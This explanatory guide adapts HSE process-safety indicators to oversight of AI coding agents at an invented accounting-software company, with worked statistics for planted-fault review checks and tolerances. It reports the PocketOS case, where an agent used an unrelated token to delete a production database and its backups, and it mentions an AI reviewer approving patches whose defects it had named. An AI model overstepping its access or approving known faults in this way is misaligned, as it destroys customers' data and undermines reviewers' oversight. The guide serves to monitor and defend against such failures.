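1. Put someone in charge and involve senior managers.
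2. Decide what could go wrong, and where.
3. List the barriers, state what success looks like for each, and choose a lagging indicator that shows when a barrier has failed.
4. Pick out the critical parts of each barrier, choose leading indicators for them, and set tolerances. A tolerance is the point at which a bad result goes to senior managers.
5. Collect and report the data.
6. Review the results, and the indicators themselves.

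This example uses an invented company that sells accounting software, and its numbers are also invented. The company's coding agents make 20,000 changes a month to its programs, and some of the agents can reach production systems, the live ones that customers use. One of 50 human reviewers has to approve each change, so each reviewer handles about 20 changes per working day.

### People and scope (steps 1 and 2)

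The company puts its head of reliability in charge, because that person doesn't manage the agents. The team includes reviewers and database engineers. HSE recommends involving employees who know from their own work how a system deteriorates.

HSE also warns that busy managers soon lose interest in a long list of indicators, so the company starts with its worst outcome, the permanent loss of production data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* describes a similar case, in which an agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, deleted the production database and its backups with a single command.

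Next, the team lists the immediate causes. An agent could run a delete command itself, or write a program that later overwrites customers' records. It could also find a password or access token that lets it do more than anyone intended. According to the PocketOS founder, the agent there used a token created for managing web addresses.

### Four barriers and eight measures (steps 3 and 4)

HSE recommends pairing a leading and a lagging indicator for each barrier, which it calls "dual assurance". But some of its leading indicators measure activity. In its worked example of a chemical storage site, HSE rejects the share of equipment inspections done on schedule because the share of equipment that works when tested is closer to the desired outcome. For alarms, though, it chooses the share of tests done on schedule. The software company avoids this inconsistency by using failures found in checks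 as the leading indicator for every barrier.

The deployment's lagging indicators are failures in use. *The Use of Process Safety Performance Indicators* (Travers, Beckett and Carter, 2008) recommends setting these at the smallest deviation that can reasonably be detected, so that there are enough events to count.

| Barrier | What success looks like | Failures found in checks | Failures in use |
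|---|---|---|---|
| **Permission limits** | No agent can change production data without approval | Staged attempts that succeed, out of 45 a month | Unapproved changes that agents make to production data |
| **Automated tests** | The tests stop every change that could destroy data | Planted faults that pass, out of 100 a month | Dangerous faults that people find after the tests passed them |
| **Human review** | Reviewers reject every dangerous change that passes the tests | Planted faults that reviewers approve, out of 60 a month | Dangerous faults that reach production after approval |
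| **Backups** | Staff can restore all the data within four hours | Trial restores that fail, out of 10 a month | Backups missing when due |

The number of staged attempts comes from a calculation for planning audits in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). If 5 percent of the possible routes to the data are open, 45 attempts chosen at random have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one open route. If every attempt in a month fails, about 6 percent of routes could still be open, by the calculation for a clean safety test.

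The company also has to define when a reviewer has caught a fault. In one part of *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a test of AI reviewers, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. People can also point out a problem and approve the change anyway. The company therefore counts a fault as caught only if the reviewer names it and rejects the change.

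### Tolerances and actions

HSE wants managers to set each tolerance, not the person responsible for the activity, who might choose one that is easy to meet. The company's managers also decide in advance what will happen after a breach, so that nobody has to argue for it under pressure.

| Barrier | Most failures allowed in checks | Most failures allowed in use | Action after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
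| **Permission limits** | 0 of 45 | 0 a month | Remove the agents' write access to production the same day |
| **Automated tests** | 28 of 100 | 8 a month | Stop agents from changing programs that write to the database until engineers improve the tests |
| **Human review** | 24 of 60 | 3 a month | Require a second reviewer for those programs, and plant 160 more faults |
| **Backups** | 0 of 10 | 0 a month | Stop agents' changes to the affected database until a trial restore works |

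Zero tolerance makes sense for gaps in permission limits, because a single gap is enough to lose a database. It would be useless for human review, since reviewers will always miss something.

Allowing 24 misses means reviewers must catch at least 36 of the 60 faults. If their long-run catch rate is 70 percent, they will fall below 36 by chance in about 4 percent of months, or roughly one false alarm every two years. If their true rate falls to 55 percent, the alarm has about a 74 percent chance of going off each month. Lowering the minimum to 33 catches would reduce false alarms but also detect fewer real declines.

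For reporting (step 5), HSE suggests that one person compile a single sheet. The company puts the two measures for each barrier side by side so a manager can see when they conflict.

### When reviewers catch 42 faults and then 33

In the first month, reviewers catch 42 of the 60 planted faults, or 70 percent. In the second they catch 33, or 55 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is approximately

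$$0.70 - 0.55 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{60} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{60}} = 0.15 \pm 0.17$$

The true change could therefore be anything from a rise of 2 percentage points to a fall of 32. If reviewers were equally good in both months, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 9 percent of the time (13 percent by a stricter test). If their true rate were 62.5 percent throughout, they would catch 42 or more about one month in seven, and 33 or fewer about equally often.

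These numbers alone aren't enough to tell whether the fall is real or just noise, but a real decline would not be surprising. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which included a survey of 2,590 developers, developers reported that writing code with AI makes review more burdensome, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

The managers can act before they settle the question. Thirty-three is below the limit of 36, so a second reviewer starts checking changes to programs that write to the database. If the alarm proves false, the reviewers will have wasted some time, which matters far less than losing customers' accounts.

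Sixty faults a month are too few to answer the question. With samples of that size, the company would detect a true fall from 70 to 55 percent only about 40 percent of the time. It would need about 160 faults in each month for an 80 percent chance. It can't repeat the first month, but it can plant 160 faults in the third and compare the result with the original 42 of 60:

- If reviewers catch about 88 (55 percent), the decline is probably real. Luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 4 percent of the time.
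- If they catch about 112 (70 percent), the second month was probably bad luck or a brief lapse.
- If they catch about 100 (62.5 percent), the company still can't tell. Reviewers may never have been as good as the first month suggested.

The company should leave the second month's result out of this comparison, because that result prompted the extra sampling. The company should also count only the first reviewer's decision on each planted fault, since adding a second reviewer would raise the catch rate even if nobody had become more careful.

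These calculations assume that the faults were equally hard each month and that each was an independent test. If the second month's faults were harder, reviewers could have done worse without becoming less careful. The company can prevent this by drawing each month's faults at random from one large pool. It should also check who reviewed them, because if one tired reviewer got 15 of the second month's faults, the result would mostly reflect that person's performance.

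### What a 100 percent review rate hides

Reviewers approved or rejected every change in both months, so the share of changes reviewed stayed at 100 percent. A manager who saw only that figure would have no reason to act.

But the possible decline matters. Suppose 20 of the month's 20,000 changes contain a fault that could destroy data, and the automated tests stop 16 of them. Four reach the reviewers. At a catch rate of 70 percent, reviewers approve an average of 1.2 dangerous changes a month, and at 55 percent they approve 1.8. That is an increase of half, from about 14 to 22 a year. (Most would not destroy anything, because the faulty code might never run or staff might restore the data in time.)

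Even if the company found every failure in use, it would need more than five years of data at each rate to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing 1.2 failures a month from 1.8. Planted faults are valuable here because the company can make as many as it needs.

The number of dangerous faults that reviewers find after the tests have passed them would also fall, from 2.8 a month to 2.2. The tests would seem to have improved, but the number would have fallen only because reviewers were missing more faults.

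HSE advises that when leading indicators are poor but the lagging one is satisfactory, the leading indicators are probably too far removed from the critical control. That advice is reasonable when failures are frequent, but here it would lead managers to dismiss the planted faults just because nothing had gone wrong yet in production.

There is evidence that real review rates can be misleading too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared changes by AI agents and by people in the same open-source projects. Agents' changes were more likely to get a review (71 percent versus 65 percent), but many were reviewed only by other AI agents. Humans reviewed almost the same share of each, at 30 and 31 percent. Bodkin and colleagues found that as leading open-source AI projects produced more code, human reviewers commented less per line. Fewer comments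 may mean cleaner code, so this is weaker evidence than a test with a planted fault.

Less human review may not always let more faults through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output. The company kept pace partly by sending many changes through AI review and automatic approval, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. This is encouraging for ordinary bugs, but the reversal rate reflects only faults that somebody noticed and provides little evidence about rare faults that destroy data.

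### Measures that people could game

The company now asks the four questions about gaming for each measure, starting with who counts the events. CCPS says a good indicator should be independent of pressure to reach a particular result.

| Measure | How someone could improve it without improving safety | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Staged attempts that succeed** | The team that runs the agents tries only routes it knows are closed | The security team chooses the routes |
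| **Unapproved changes to production data** | Someone approves changes afterward | Count from a log that records the time of approval |
| **Planted faults that pass the tests** | Engineers write tests for the faults they have seen | Another team writes new faults and uses each only once |
| **Faults found after the tests** | Staff call a dangerous fault minor | Write the definition down, and have another team reclassify a sample |
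| **Planted faults that reviewers approve** | The review manager plants easy faults or warns reviewers | Another team plants them without notice |
| **Faults that reach production** | Nobody looks for them | Database engineers compare a random sample of records with the original transactions |
| **Trial restores that fail** | The backup team picks databases that it knows will work | Choose the databases at random |
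| **Backups missing when due** | An empty file counts as a backup | Count unreadable and unusually small files as missing |

Advance notice would spoil some of these checks. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which developers must explain their work without AI help, with too little notice to study what they didn't understand. The company could use similar interviews after a breach to find out whether reviewers missed the faults because they hurried or because they didn't understand the code.

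Even with these changes, reviewers could raise their catch rate by rejecting almost everything and inventing plausible faults, so the company also tracks how many harmless changes they reject. It keeps the results out of individual appraisals because each reviewer sees only about one planted fault a month, and a single miss is very weak evidence of how careful that person is.

### What to reset when the model changes

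HSE suggests reviewing the full set of indicators every few years, which is much too slow for a company that may replace its agents' model within months. Travers and colleagues recommend updating the indicators after any modification to the plant or process, and replacing the model should count as a modification.

The catch rates for tests and reviewers need new baselines. Suppose the old model's typical mistake was a delete command with a missing condition, which reviewers had learned to spot. The new model might rarely make that mistake but write plausible code that converts old records incorrectly. Reviewers who caught 70 percent of the old model's mistakes might catch a much smaller share of the new model's.

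In the first month after the change, the company could plant 160 faults of the old kind and 160 based on the new model's own mistakes. If reviewers catch the old faults as often as before but miss many of the new ones, they need training in what to look for. If they miss many of both kinds, they are probably overloaded.

The failures in use should start a new series, because the estimate of 20 dangerous changes a month came from the old model. The second reviewer should stay until the new baselines are established. The backup figures can continue as one series, since backups don't depend on which model wrote the code. The limits on permissions haven't changed, but the security team should repeat all 45 attempts before the new model gets access and add any new methods that the model tried in testing.

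If an AI model helps with review, replacing that model also requires new baselines. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet reported missing functionality 9 and 10 times, respectively, while Claude Haiku reported it once. A company that switched to a cheaper reviewing model could keep its 100 percent review rate but lose much of its ability to notice missing functionality.

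### Costs and hazards that nobody listed

If each planted fault takes an engineer an hour to write, each staged attempt half an hour and each trial restore two hours, the checks take about 200 hours a month, somewhat more than one full-time job. Months with extra sampling take many more hours. A planted fault could also reach production if a reviewer approves it, so an automatic block has to remove each one before release, and somebody has to test the block.

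There is little evidence on whether the method is worth this cost. Two years after the guide appeared, Travers and colleagues, who all worked for HSE, had only informal feedback from companies, though it was very positive. They thought much of the benefit came from developing the indicators, which made people look for weaknesses in their barriers. If so, a company might gain a lot from a few days of discussion and less from the monthly figures.

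*Developing System-Based Leading Indicators for Proactive Risk Management* (Khawaji, 2012) criticizes HSE's guide and similar ones for treating barriers as independent and accidents as simple chains of events. The thesis, supervised by Nancy Leveson, shares her objection that such indicators miss unsafe interactions. At PocketOS, for example, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, according to its founder, so one command defeated two barriers. The invented company's trial restores could all succeed even if its backups had the same weakness. To find it, the security team would have to use the agent's own credentials to try to destroy a test database and its backups together.

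Khawaji also warns that companies that use likelihood to narrow the scope can overlook unlikely events. This company narrowed its scope further, to one outcome, so none of its eight measures would reveal an agent that sent customers' accounts to a stranger or broke into another company's system.

Even within that scope, the team thought mainly about sudden losses. An agent could introduce a small rounding error that slowly corrupts customers' balances for four months. If the company keeps backups for three months, every copy will contain corrupted records, but every trial restore will still succeed. The database engineers' comparison with the original transactions might reveal the error if their sample included the affected accounts. Otherwise the first warning would probably be a customer's complaint to the support desk, which isn't on the safety team's list of sources.
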